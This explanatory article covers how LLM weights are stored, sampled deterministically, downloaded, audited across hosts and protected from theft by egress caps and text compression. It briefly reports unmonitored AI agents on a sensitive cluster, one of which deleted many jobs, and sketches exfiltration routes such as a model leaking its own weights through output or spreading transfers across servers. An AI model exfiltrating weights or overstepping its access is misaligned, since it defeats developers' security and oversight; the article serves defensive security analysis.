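# Copying and Reproducing Large Language Models: Weight Theft, Randomness and Determinism

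## What a language model is made of and how it picks its words

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text, such as a question, and continues it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The model has two parts. One is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, set during training. The other is a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with the input text to produce an output. Running a trained model is called inference.

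A language model's weights and the program that runs them are ordinary computer data, so anyone who obtains both can run the model. This makes the weight file worth stealing. Even with both, it can be hard to get the same answer twice, because the program normally picks each piece of text partly by chance.

### Weights, and the program that runs them

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) estimates that current models have between about a billion and a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, their files range from a few gigabytes to a few terabytes. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. The program that trains and runs a model can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a small GPT-type model and generates text with it in 200 lines of plain Python. Commercial software is far longer, but in Karpathy's view the additional code only improves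 efficiency.

Developers release these parts in different combinations. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, in which a company may publish the program and keep the weights private, or publish the weights under a restrictive licence. For copying, the most important distinction is between models people can download and models they can only query. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight when its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. Users of a closed model see only the text they send and the text they get back. In between, the provider may add instructions to the prompt,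 filter the output, or run several models.

A hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, may also change over time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance at recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% from one version to the next. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

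### From text to scores

The program works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the program picks one token at each step. The number of possible continuations grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different texts of only 20 tokens.

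To pick the next token, the program passes everything written so far (the context) through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights. The result is a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the context. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own learned list of the same length, $w_i$, and a learned constant $b_i$. Its score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i,$$

which is large when the two lists line up. These scores are the logits. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service case in which the context list is (1.0, 0.5). The token that would start an order lookup has the list (2.0, 1.0) and no constant, so its logit is $2.0 \times 1.0 + 1.0 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. The token that would deny the request has the list (−1.0, 0.0) and ends up at −1.0.

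Nothing up to this point involves chance. The same weights, the same tokens and the same arithmetic give the same logits. (Commercial servers do not always keep the arithmetic the same, and answers can therefore vary even when the program makes no random draw.)

### Temperature

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

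$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. It alters how strongly differences between the logits affect the probabilities, but not the logits themselves.

Suppose the context is "The weather today is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "sunny", "cold" and "strange", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the first row of probabilities below. At $T = 0.5$ every logit doubles before the exponential, which raises the probability of "sunny" and lowers the other two.

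| Temperature | "sunny" | "cold" | "strange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row does not come from the formula, which would divide by zero at $T = 0$. As $T$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of "sunny" approaches one; at $T = 0.1$ it is already above 0.9999. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts a temperature of zero usually treats it as a special case and picks the token with the highest score. This is greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly, the software usually picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, so the choice is still not random.

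Greedy decoding is predictable, but it produces dull text that tends to fall into loops. Sampling at $T = 1$ can pick any token, including implausible ones, whose combined probability Aboulalaâ puts at perhaps 3%. At that rate, a 500-token answer is almost certain to include at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Most systems therefore remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to $p$. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

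### Drawing a token

Programs have two common ways of making the draw. The more intuitive one, the inverse probability transform, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At $T = 1$, "sunny" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "cold" the stretch from 0.665 to 0.910, and "strange" the rest. The program then draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. The stretch for "cold" has length 0.245, equal to its probability, so $u$ lands there 24.5% of the time.

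The number $u$ comes from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random. If it starts from the same number, called the seed, it produces the same sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that scrambles the seed together with the token's position in the text, so every position has its own reproducible $u$.

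Suppose the seed yields $u = 0.80$. At $T = 1$ that falls on "cold", and it will do so every time the step is repeated with the same seed and the same probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ the stretch for "sunny" reaches 0.867, so the same $u$ gives "sunny". The seed fixes $u$, but the chosen token also depends on the probabilities, and a small change in them can change the token. With $u = 0.6650$ the result at $T = 1$ is "sunny", whose stretch ends at 0.6652. If that token's logit drops from 2 to 1.998, the stretch ends at 0.6648 and the same seed gives "cold".

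Hydari and Iqbal argue that two copies of a model with the same weights, context, sampling code and generator state will write the same answer from start to finish. At each step, the copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Each adds that token to its context, so the contexts still match at the next step. Their demonstration loads GPT-2, a small older model, twice on an ordinary processor and gives each copy its own generator with the seed 12345. Each copy then writes 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.8. With matching software versions, the two texts should be identical, even though both copies are sampling throughout. Once a single token differs, the contexts differ too, and the rest of the two answers may be completely different.

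The other way of drawing is the Gumbel-max trick. Here the program draws a separate $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, converts each into what statisticians call Gumbel noise, adds the noise to the scores, and takes the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + G_i\right), \qquad G_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i).$$

It is not obvious that this gives the softmax probabilities, but Aboulalaâ has a short proof. Write $s_i = z_i/T$ and $S = \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The chance that token $i$'s total stays below some value $x$ is $\exp(-e^{s_i}e^{-x})$. Token $i$ wins if its total lands at $x$ and all the others stay below $x$. Adding this up over every possible $x$ gives

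$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_i}e^{-x}\exp(-S e^{-x})\,dx = \frac{e^{s_i}}{S},$$

which is exactly the softmax probability.

In the weather example, draws of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50 become noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. At $T = 1$ the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so "cold" wins. At $T = 0.5$ they are 3.81, 3.50 and 0.37, so "sunny" wins. Again, changing the temperature changes the chosen word even though the random draws are the same.

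Gumbel-max suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, because it handles all tokens at once, without sorting or a running sum. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the widely used serving program vLLM draws this way, while Ollama and Hugging Face's software use the inverse transform. Both methods are deterministic once the seed and the probabilities are fixed. However, the same seed will generally not produce the same text under the two methods, because the inverse transform uses one random number per step and Gumbel-max uses one for every entry in the vocabulary.

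Some implementations use an equivalent form that adds $T \times G_i$ to the raw logit. This selects the same token, and at $T = 0$ the noise term disappears, leaving greedy decoding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to check a provider's output against a trusted copy of the model. When the two sides shared a seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and small numerical differences in the logits account for the rest. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes recording the noise behind an existing text, changing the prompt, and generating again with the same noise, so that the prompt is the only input that changes.

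### What "the same answer" can mean

An engineer who promises "the same answer" may mean one of three things. The first is that every stored number along the way, including the logits, is identical to the last bit. The second is only that the text is the same, with the same tokens in the same order. The third is that each possible answer comes up with the same frequency over many runs, even if individual runs differ. In the weather example, a thousand runs at $T = 1$ with fresh seeds should give "sunny" about 665 times, though any two of those runs may disagree.

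Two runs of a model can produce the same text from slightly different numbers. Greedy decoding picks "sunny" whether its logit is 2 or 1.998, as long as no other word has a higher logit. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), which studies models split across varying numbers of GPUs, therefore measures text and numbers separately. It counts the distinct texts among repeated runs, and a count of one means that every run produced the same text. To compare the numbers, it finds the largest difference between runs in the five highest probabilities at each position, then averages these differences over all positions. Only an average of zero counts as bitwise identical.

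Terminology in this area is not settled. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, uses "bitwise replay" for a run that gives identical tokens or output bytes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies "bitwise determinism" to the intermediate numbers as well. The stricter usage is better because two runs with the same text but different logits may produce different next tokens.

How closely a model's output must be reproduced depends on the purpose. Verma tested prefix caching, a shortcut in which the server reuses earlier work on prompts that begin alike. With greedy decoding, switching it on changed the wording of 34 to 47% of answers to school mathematics problems, depending on the model. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, though between 1.1 and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong and others went from wrong to right. That is probably good enough for a benchmark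 score, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular text came from a particular model. Besides the seed, Verma's list of requirements for exact replay includes the exact weights and tokenizer, the raw bytes of the prompt, software and driver versions, the type and number of GPUs, the numerical precision, and even which other requests the server was handling at the time.

### What "a copy" can mean

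The simplest copy of a model is a bit-for-bit copy of its weight file, whether downloaded or stolen. If it runs with the same software on the same hardware, it can in principle reproduce the original's answers, including the exact logits.

Someone without access to the weight file can instead collect the model's answers and train a second model on them, a method called distillation. The second model may behave like the first, but it has its own weights, possibly fewer of them, and may have a different architecture.

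Someone can also retrain a model from the original recipe, if the developer has published it. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines the result: the training code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software versions and the hardware. The random numbers are hard to reproduce because they depend on how the work happened to spread across many machines as well as on the seed. By Hatta's account, even a release that discloses all 17 components in the most complete class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework does not guarantee that a rebuild will have bit-identical weights. The difficulty is practical, since Hatta cites earlier work in which researchers retrained seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices. For a model with a trillion weights, though, full reproduction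 costs more than most who might want to try it can afford.

Comparing files is not a complete test either because, as Aboulalaâ points out, two different sets of weights can define the same model. Reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the connections to match changes the file but, in exact arithmetic, leaves the probabilities the same. A distilled or retrained model, by contrast, has its own weights, and can be expected at most to give a similar distribution of answers. Using the original's seed will not make it repeat the original's text, except by luck or where both models are nearly certain of the next word.

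## Downloading an openly published model

Copying an open-weight model is an ordinary file transfer, and anyone can work out beforehand how long it will take and what machine the copy will need. One example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. The accompanying description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses about 4 bits per weight.

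### The size of the file

Eight bits make a byte, so

$$\text{file size in bytes} = \text{number of weights} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}.$$

One trillion weights take 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's earlier model, Kimi K2, has one trillion weights, and the page for its base version, *Kimi-K2-Base*, is tagged as 8-bit. The software blogger Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put Kimi K2's files at 958.52 GB, about 4% less than the 1 TB calculated for one trillion 8-bit weights.

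For K3 the formula gives 1.4 TB at exactly 4 bits. The actual download is larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported 1.56 TB, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,560.94 GB. Part of the difference comes from the MXFP4 format, which adds an 8-bit scale factor to each block of 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB. The rest probably comes from weights that Moonshot kept at higher precision. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to alternative groups called experts. Each layer has 896 experts and uses only 16 of them for any one token. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, lists MXFP4 for the experts and 16 bits for the remaining "dense" parts. About 50 billion weights at 16 bits, under 2% of the model, would account for the rest of the difference, but this is an estimate because the 2.8 trillion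 total is rounded.

Moonshot's release on Hugging Face has 118 files, 96 of which hold weights. Most of the weight files are about 17 GB each. The others are small and include the licence, the settings and a few short Python programs.

### How long the copy takes

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the download time in seconds is the size in bytes times eight, divided by the speed. One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 1 Gbit/s, or $10^9$ bits per second, downloading it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

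| Model | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 billion weights at 16 bits | 14.6 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 123 billion weights at 16 bits | 246 GB | 5.5 hours | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

These download times are best cases, since few connections run at full speed for hours. Still, a household with a decent connection could download K3 to a 2 TB disk in a day and a half. A thief's transfer time also depends on file size and connection speed, which is why some defences cap how much data may leave a data center.

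### The machine that runs the copy

Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. The program needs the weights for every token it generates, so they should all be in memory, ideally the GPUs' own. *Model weights*, Mistral AI's list of its older models, gives a minimum of 16 GB of memory for the 7.3-billion-weight model and 250 GB for the 123-billion-weight model, just above the size of their files at 16 bits per weight.

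Mixture-of-experts models also need enough memory for all their weights, because each token may use different experts. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B uses only 39.1 billion of its 140.6 billion weights for a given token but still needs 300 GB. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, less than 4% of the total, but needs memory for all 2.8 trillion.

The developers of the serving program vLLM estimated shortly before the release that K3 would need at least 1,680 GB of GPU memory. Their deployment recipe, *Kimi-K3* (2026), specifies eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs or two machines with eight of the older H200 each. One H200 machine has 1,128 GB, too little for the weights alone. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model "can barely fit" in a single machine with eight B300 GPUs. Eight B300s have about 2,300 GB, which leaves some 740 GB after loading the weights. Much of that goes to the KV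 cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the program doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every token. The cache grows with longer conversations and more simultaneous users.

It is possible to rent the hardware. The day after the release, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 GPUs, a type that the vLLM recipe did not list as supported, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The GPUs cost $64 per hour, or about $1,500 a day, whether or not anyone sends a request. According to Willison, most commercial hosts charged $15 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy about 100 million output tokens. For one person, a private copy makes financial sense only at enormous volumes, though it has other advantages, such as privacy and the certainty that nobody will change the model.

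Quantizing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 saves about 75% of both memory and disk space, according to Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a 4-bit version of Kimi K2. K3 already has most of that saving, since it would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits throughout. Moonshot applied the 4-bit rounding during the later stages of training so that the weights could adapt to it. The 4-bit file is therefore the original rather than a degraded copy.

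Others have compressed it further. The smallest version that Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model locally, recommends takes 594 GB, 62% less than the original. Unsloth calls it a 1-bit version, but 594 GB spread over 2.8 trillion weights is about 1.7 bits each. It needs at least 610 GB of memory, which can be a mixture of GPU memory and the cheaper ordinary kind. With less, Unsloth warns, the program still works but has to fetch weights from the disk as it goes, which is much slower. Rounding this coarse costs some quality, and an ordinary user has to weigh that against the price of a larger machine. (A thief who only wants to move the file out, and can unpack it later, could accept methods that nobody would use for serving.)

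### Checking the copy

A downloaded file can be exactly the same as the original, and a user can verify this with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which for SHA-256 is 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash on the page of each large weight file. The user runs the same function on the downloaded copy and compares the two strings. For K3 this means 96 comparisons, which a short script can do. If one fails, the user only has to download that file again.

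Some publishers use other hash functions. Mistral AI, for example, gives an MD5 hash for its first 7-billion-weight model. Cryptographers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so MD5 is better at catching damaged downloads than deliberate forgeries.

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not how close a modified version is to the original. Files that differ in one bit fail to match, just as unrelated files do. A hash also doesn't help someone who sends requests to a host, because they can't check the file on the host's machines. The host could publish the correct hash and load a different file.

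### The same weights at different hosts

Any company with enough GPUs can serve an open-weight model, within the terms of its licence. On the day of K3's release, Willison counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. These companies start from the same published file, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists many choices each makes, including the quantization, the longest text it accepts and the safety filters it adds. Several studies have measured how much these choices change the answers.

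The largest recent one asked hosts for single words. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, had collected answers from 94 models to 96 requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", with eight answers per question for nearly all of them. Models tend to give the same popular answers, but each also has odd preferences that it repeats. Parikh's method counts how often each model gave each answer, then scores an unknown model's answers against every set of counts:

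$$\text{score of model } m = \sum \log \frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1\,V}.$$

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers. For each one, $n$ is the number of times model $m$ gave the same answer to that question, $N$ is the number of answers on record for $m$, and $V$ is the number of different answers from all models combined, plus one. Suppose $N$ is 8, $V$ is 20 and the unknown model answers "petrichor". If a candidate gave that answer six times out of eight, the fraction is 6.1/10, or 0.61. If a second candidate never gave it, the fraction is 0.1/10, or 0.01. This one unusual word therefore favours the first candidate over the second by 61 to 1. In trials on known models, the method identified the right one out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using 40 answers.

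In October 2026 Parikh applied this to open models on OpenRouter, sending all 96 questions four times to each host of each model, at temperature 1. The audit cost $7.20. It produced usable scores for 96 combinations of host and model, covering 13 models, and identified 92 of those combinations as the model the host claimed to serve.

A second, more sensitive test compared each host's answers with the pooled answers of the other hosts of the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed by more than chance would explain. The statistical correction that Parikh used allows for about one false alarm among those 22. A few others may have been flagged only because the pool contained a host with abnormal answers, which makes normal hosts look unusual. Even so, 18 of the 22 came out as the right model in the first test, so most of the differences were variations within a model. One cause was the setting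 for reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before answering. Of 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason nearly every time, three never did, and one did so on 38% of requests.

Of the four hosts that failed the first test, one offered Kimi K2.5 but gave answers like those of the older Kimi K2. This was probably due to a setting, because when Parikh switched reasoning off at the other K2.5 hosts, the three that returned usable answers also looked like Kimi K2. Two other failures remain unexplained. The fourth host advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When asked its name, the model answered Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The billing also matched Gemma 4. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and for three test messages the host charged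 for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly what Gemma 4's hosts charge, while Maverick's other hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, which explains none of these three independent signs, and it did not address the token counts. Within a week the offer had disappeared from OpenRouter.

A host can pass an identification check while serving a worse version of the model. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) measured quality instead, by running standard tests on 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

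| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Tokens per second | 248 | 2,988 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 |

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the quality gap to precision. The six versions that hosts ran at 8 bits or sold as faster "turbo" products scored on average 9 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test than the 13 versions labelled as 16-bit. Lower precision plausibly reduces scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems per attempt. And OpenAI published most of this model's weights at 4 bits, so running them at 16 bits adds no information. The low-scoring hosts may also have differed from the others in ways besides precision.

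Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and measured how far each host's choice of tokens strayed from what their own 16-bit copy would have chosen. Groq stayed within the range they saw when they cut the precision of their own copy's KV cache to 8 bits. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra strayed further. Karvonen and colleagues read this as evidence of a different configuration and caution against treating it as a measure of quality.

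Model developers have noticed the problem too, since a badly configured host makes their model look bad. Moonshot AI acknowledged that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and released a set of tests in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, with its own service's scores for comparison. That service scores 98.4% on AIME 2025 with specified settings, for example, so a host that scores much lower has probably misconfigured something.

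### Why a chat window cannot hand over the file

Customers of a host receive only text, so Parikh had to infer the model from its answers. Customers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also receive only text. When someone types "send me your weights", the server handles the message like any other. The program multiplies by the weights at each step but never places them in the context, so the model has no list of them to read from, and any numbers it gives in reply are made up. Similarly, a person who speaks French could not write down the strengths of the brain connections that let them speak it.

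Many services also let the model run programs or open files, normally on a separate machine that does not hold the weight file. However, a developer might let a model work as an engineer on its internal systems, where the file could be within reach. The developer would then need access controls to protect the file, as it would with a human employee.

A model that could read its own weight file could send it through an ordinary chat only very slowly. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17.3 bits, and the 1.56 TB file would take at least 720 billion tokens. In vLLM's test without special acceleration, K3 generated 118 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, the transfer would take about 190 years. A large service generates text for many users at once, so its total output could leak the weights faster than any one conversation.

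### A released file cannot be recalled

In February 2023 Meta announced its first four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion weights each, and gave the files to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. At 16 bits the four models total about 236 GB, which takes a little over five hours to download at 100 Mbit/s. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the files kept circulating. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop at 4 bits.

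A licence still gives a publisher some control over what companies do openly. Under K3's licence, as Willison quotes it, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot can enforce that against a known company, but it cannot delete the file from anyone's disk. Another Hugging Face account has a complete copy of K3 dated 27 July, the day of the release.

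## Limiting how much data can leave the data center

A company that keeps its weights private has to prevent the first unauthorised copy, because it cannot recall a stolen file, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. Most of its defences are ordinary computer security, such as approvals, hardware keys and software that looks for intruders. One defence, a cap on outgoing traffic called an egress limit, relies on the weight file being large. If only a small amount of data can leave the data center each day, an intruder who has already broken in still needs a long time to get the whole file out.

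### Anthropic's cap

Anthropic announced a limit on outgoing data, called an egress limit, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The limit is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A thief who ran the stolen weights on other machines would avoid the filters that Anthropic puts around the model. Anthropic says its approach includes more than 100 security controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but it described the egress limit as more specific to protecting weights.

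Anthropic said that it had "preliminary" controls on traffic leaving the environments that hold weights, and that its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use pointed to a theft. Over time, it expected to make the limits so low that copying out the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already taken over much of its systems. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the control experimental and lists as a side benefit that engineers who want to cap outgoing data first have to find out what goes out and why. Anthropic has not published the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

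Anthropic's 2026 statements add little detail. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company put egress controls first in a list of ten notable measures and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its 2025 hope. Anthropic published a second risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the second report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the egress controls have a caveat.

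No other leading developer appears to have announced a cap on traffic from the machines that hold its weights, though some may have one they haven't disclosed.

### How long a copy takes

The copying time $t$ for a model of size $S$ follows from the same division as a download time, with the outflow $R$ that the cap permits in place of the connection's speed:

$$t = \frac{S}{R}.$$

A thief needs at least one day to copy a 1 TB model out of the data center under a cap of 1 TB a day, and at least 100 days under a cap of 10 GB a day. Without a cap, only the speed of the connection limits the thief, and a 100 Gbit/s connection can transfer the model in 80 seconds.

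| Permitted outflow per day | As a constant speed | 1 TB model | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 10 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 926 Mbit/s | 2.4 hours | 3.7 hours | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s | 1 day | 1.6 days | 10 days |
| 100 GB | 9.3 Mbit/s | 10 days | 16 days | 100 days |
| 10 GB | 0.93 Mbit/s | 100 days | 156 days | 2.7 years |

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed defending weights this way about two years before Rinberg (2026) took up the idea in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. The approach is appealing because the formula holds whatever the intruder controls on the inside. If a single wire leads out of a GPU and carries at most 100 GB a day, someone with complete control of the GPU can still remove only that much. Rinberg points out that the limiter can be simple, either a program of fewer than 200 lines or a connection that is physically too narrow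 to carry more. Engineers can check something this simple much more thoroughly than most security software.

However, the cap has to apply to the data center as a whole. Rinberg gives the example of an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server, which takes eight seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s.

### Why the cap cannot be very low

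Answers to customers leave through the same connection a thief would use to steal the weights, so the cap must be at least as high as normal outgoing traffic. Rinberg guesses that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text per day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. If so, a cap equal to normal traffic would delay a thief by about a day.

Rinberg bases the 1 TB of text on OpenRouter's traffic, which was about a trillion tokens per day in November 2025. The estimate assumes that OpenAI handles four times as many tokens, that half of them are output, and that each takes two bytes. Those assumptions should give 4 TB, because a trillion two-byte tokens take up 2 TB, not the 500 GB in Rinberg's footnote. Half is probably too high for the output share, though. A commenter on the post puts it at 10%, also using OpenRouter's numbers, which would give 0.8 TB.

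The commenter's own estimate is based on Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If 10% were output, that is 200 TB of text per month, or about 7 TB per day. If Google has ten data centers, each produces 0.7 TB per day. Google's traffic had doubled in the previous two months, and eight more months at that pace would raise the figure to about 11 TB per data center per day. For model size, the commenter cites Elon Musk's statement that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion weights, which take up 1.5 TB at 4 bits per weight or 3 TB at 8 bits. The commenter settles on 1 to 10 TB for both model size and daily output per data center, and Rinberg largely agreed.

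All of these numbers are rough, but the copying time depends only on their ratio. Copying takes one day whether the weights and the daily outgoing data are both 1 TB or both 10 TB. Across the commenter's ranges, it takes between 2.4 hours and ten days.

A real cap also needs headroom, because traffic has peaks. A limiter can allow short bursts while enforcing a fixed daily total, but that total still has to cover a busy day. Another commenter objected that a company would surely notice if all its customers' requests failed for 24 hours while a thief used the whole connection. Rinberg accepted this and replied that the estimate scales, so a thief who can use only 10% of the permitted traffic needs ten days instead of one. The headroom is more useful to the thief than the capacity customers are using, because taking it slows nobody down. If normal traffic is 1 TB a day and the cap is twice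 that, the unused half is enough to copy out a 1 TB model in a day.

### Hours, weeks or years

How much a delay of one day or ten helps depends on how quickly the company can react. Rinberg distinguishes thefts by their speed. The fastest finish before anyone can intervene, so an alarm is useless. If the copying takes days or weeks, security staff can notice it, find the intruder and cut the connection. If it takes about two years, the theft hardly matters, because newer models will have replaced the stolen one before the thief has all of it.

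In Rinberg's plan, the egress limit should lengthen a theft from hours to weeks, and monitoring and response should lengthen it from weeks to years. The limit and monitoring reinforce each other, because a thief who expects large transfers to raise an alarm has to send less than the cap allows, which lengthens the theft further. Interrupting a theft halfway is nearly as good as preventing it, because the model can't run from half a weight file. If the company retires the model in the meantime, the thief has to start again with the next one.

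Making a theft take years instead of weeks protects a company's commercial lead better than it protects the public. A rival gains little from a two-year-old model, but the model would still be just as useful to someone who wants help with a weapon, which is the danger ASL-3 is meant to address.

Detection can also be slow. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling firms who had obtained an access key and were using models without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights, and they got in through the vendors' platform, which Anthropic may watch less closely than its weight storage. In another incident, which ai.rud.is describes, unmonitored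 AI agents were working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. If a theft of weights took as long to discover as the contractors' access did, a cap that delayed the theft by one day would make no difference, and a ten-day delay might not either.

### Compressing the answers

Greenblatt also proposed compressing the model's answers, which lets a company lower the cap without turning customers away. The server compresses each answer before it leaves the protected area, and a machine outside decompresses it and sends it to the customer. A thief can also compress the weights, which shortens the copying time in proportion. But text is much easier to compress than weights, so the company gains more than the thief does.

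Compression is usually measured by the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size. The common program gzip reaches about 0.33 on most text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use language models and reach much lower ratios.

Their lossless method, arithmetic coding, restores every character. It uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which a model gives probability $p$, so predictable text takes few bits. In the weather example from the first section, "sunny", with its probability of 0.665, takes 0.59 bits, "cold" takes 2.03 and "strange" 3.47. Weighted by probability, the average is 1.2 bits per word. Without compression, a token takes about 17 bits. The machine outside runs the same small model, computes the same probabilities and converts the bits back into text. If the two machines' calculations differ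 even slightly, the receiver may decode the wrong token and then everything after it wrongly too.

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to compress real conversations between people and chatbots to a ratio of 0.18. They then trained adapters, small sets of additional weights that specialise the model in a subject such as medicine or mathematics, and the ratio fell to 0.09. Choosing the adapter from the customer's question, before the answer was generated, worked almost as well, with a ratio of 0.10.

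Further savings require changing the text. Few customers need a particular wording, so the large model can rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On mathematics and programming problems, this gave compression ratios between 0.034 and 0.039. Generating ten answers and keeping the most compressible one saved less, with a ratio of 0.063.

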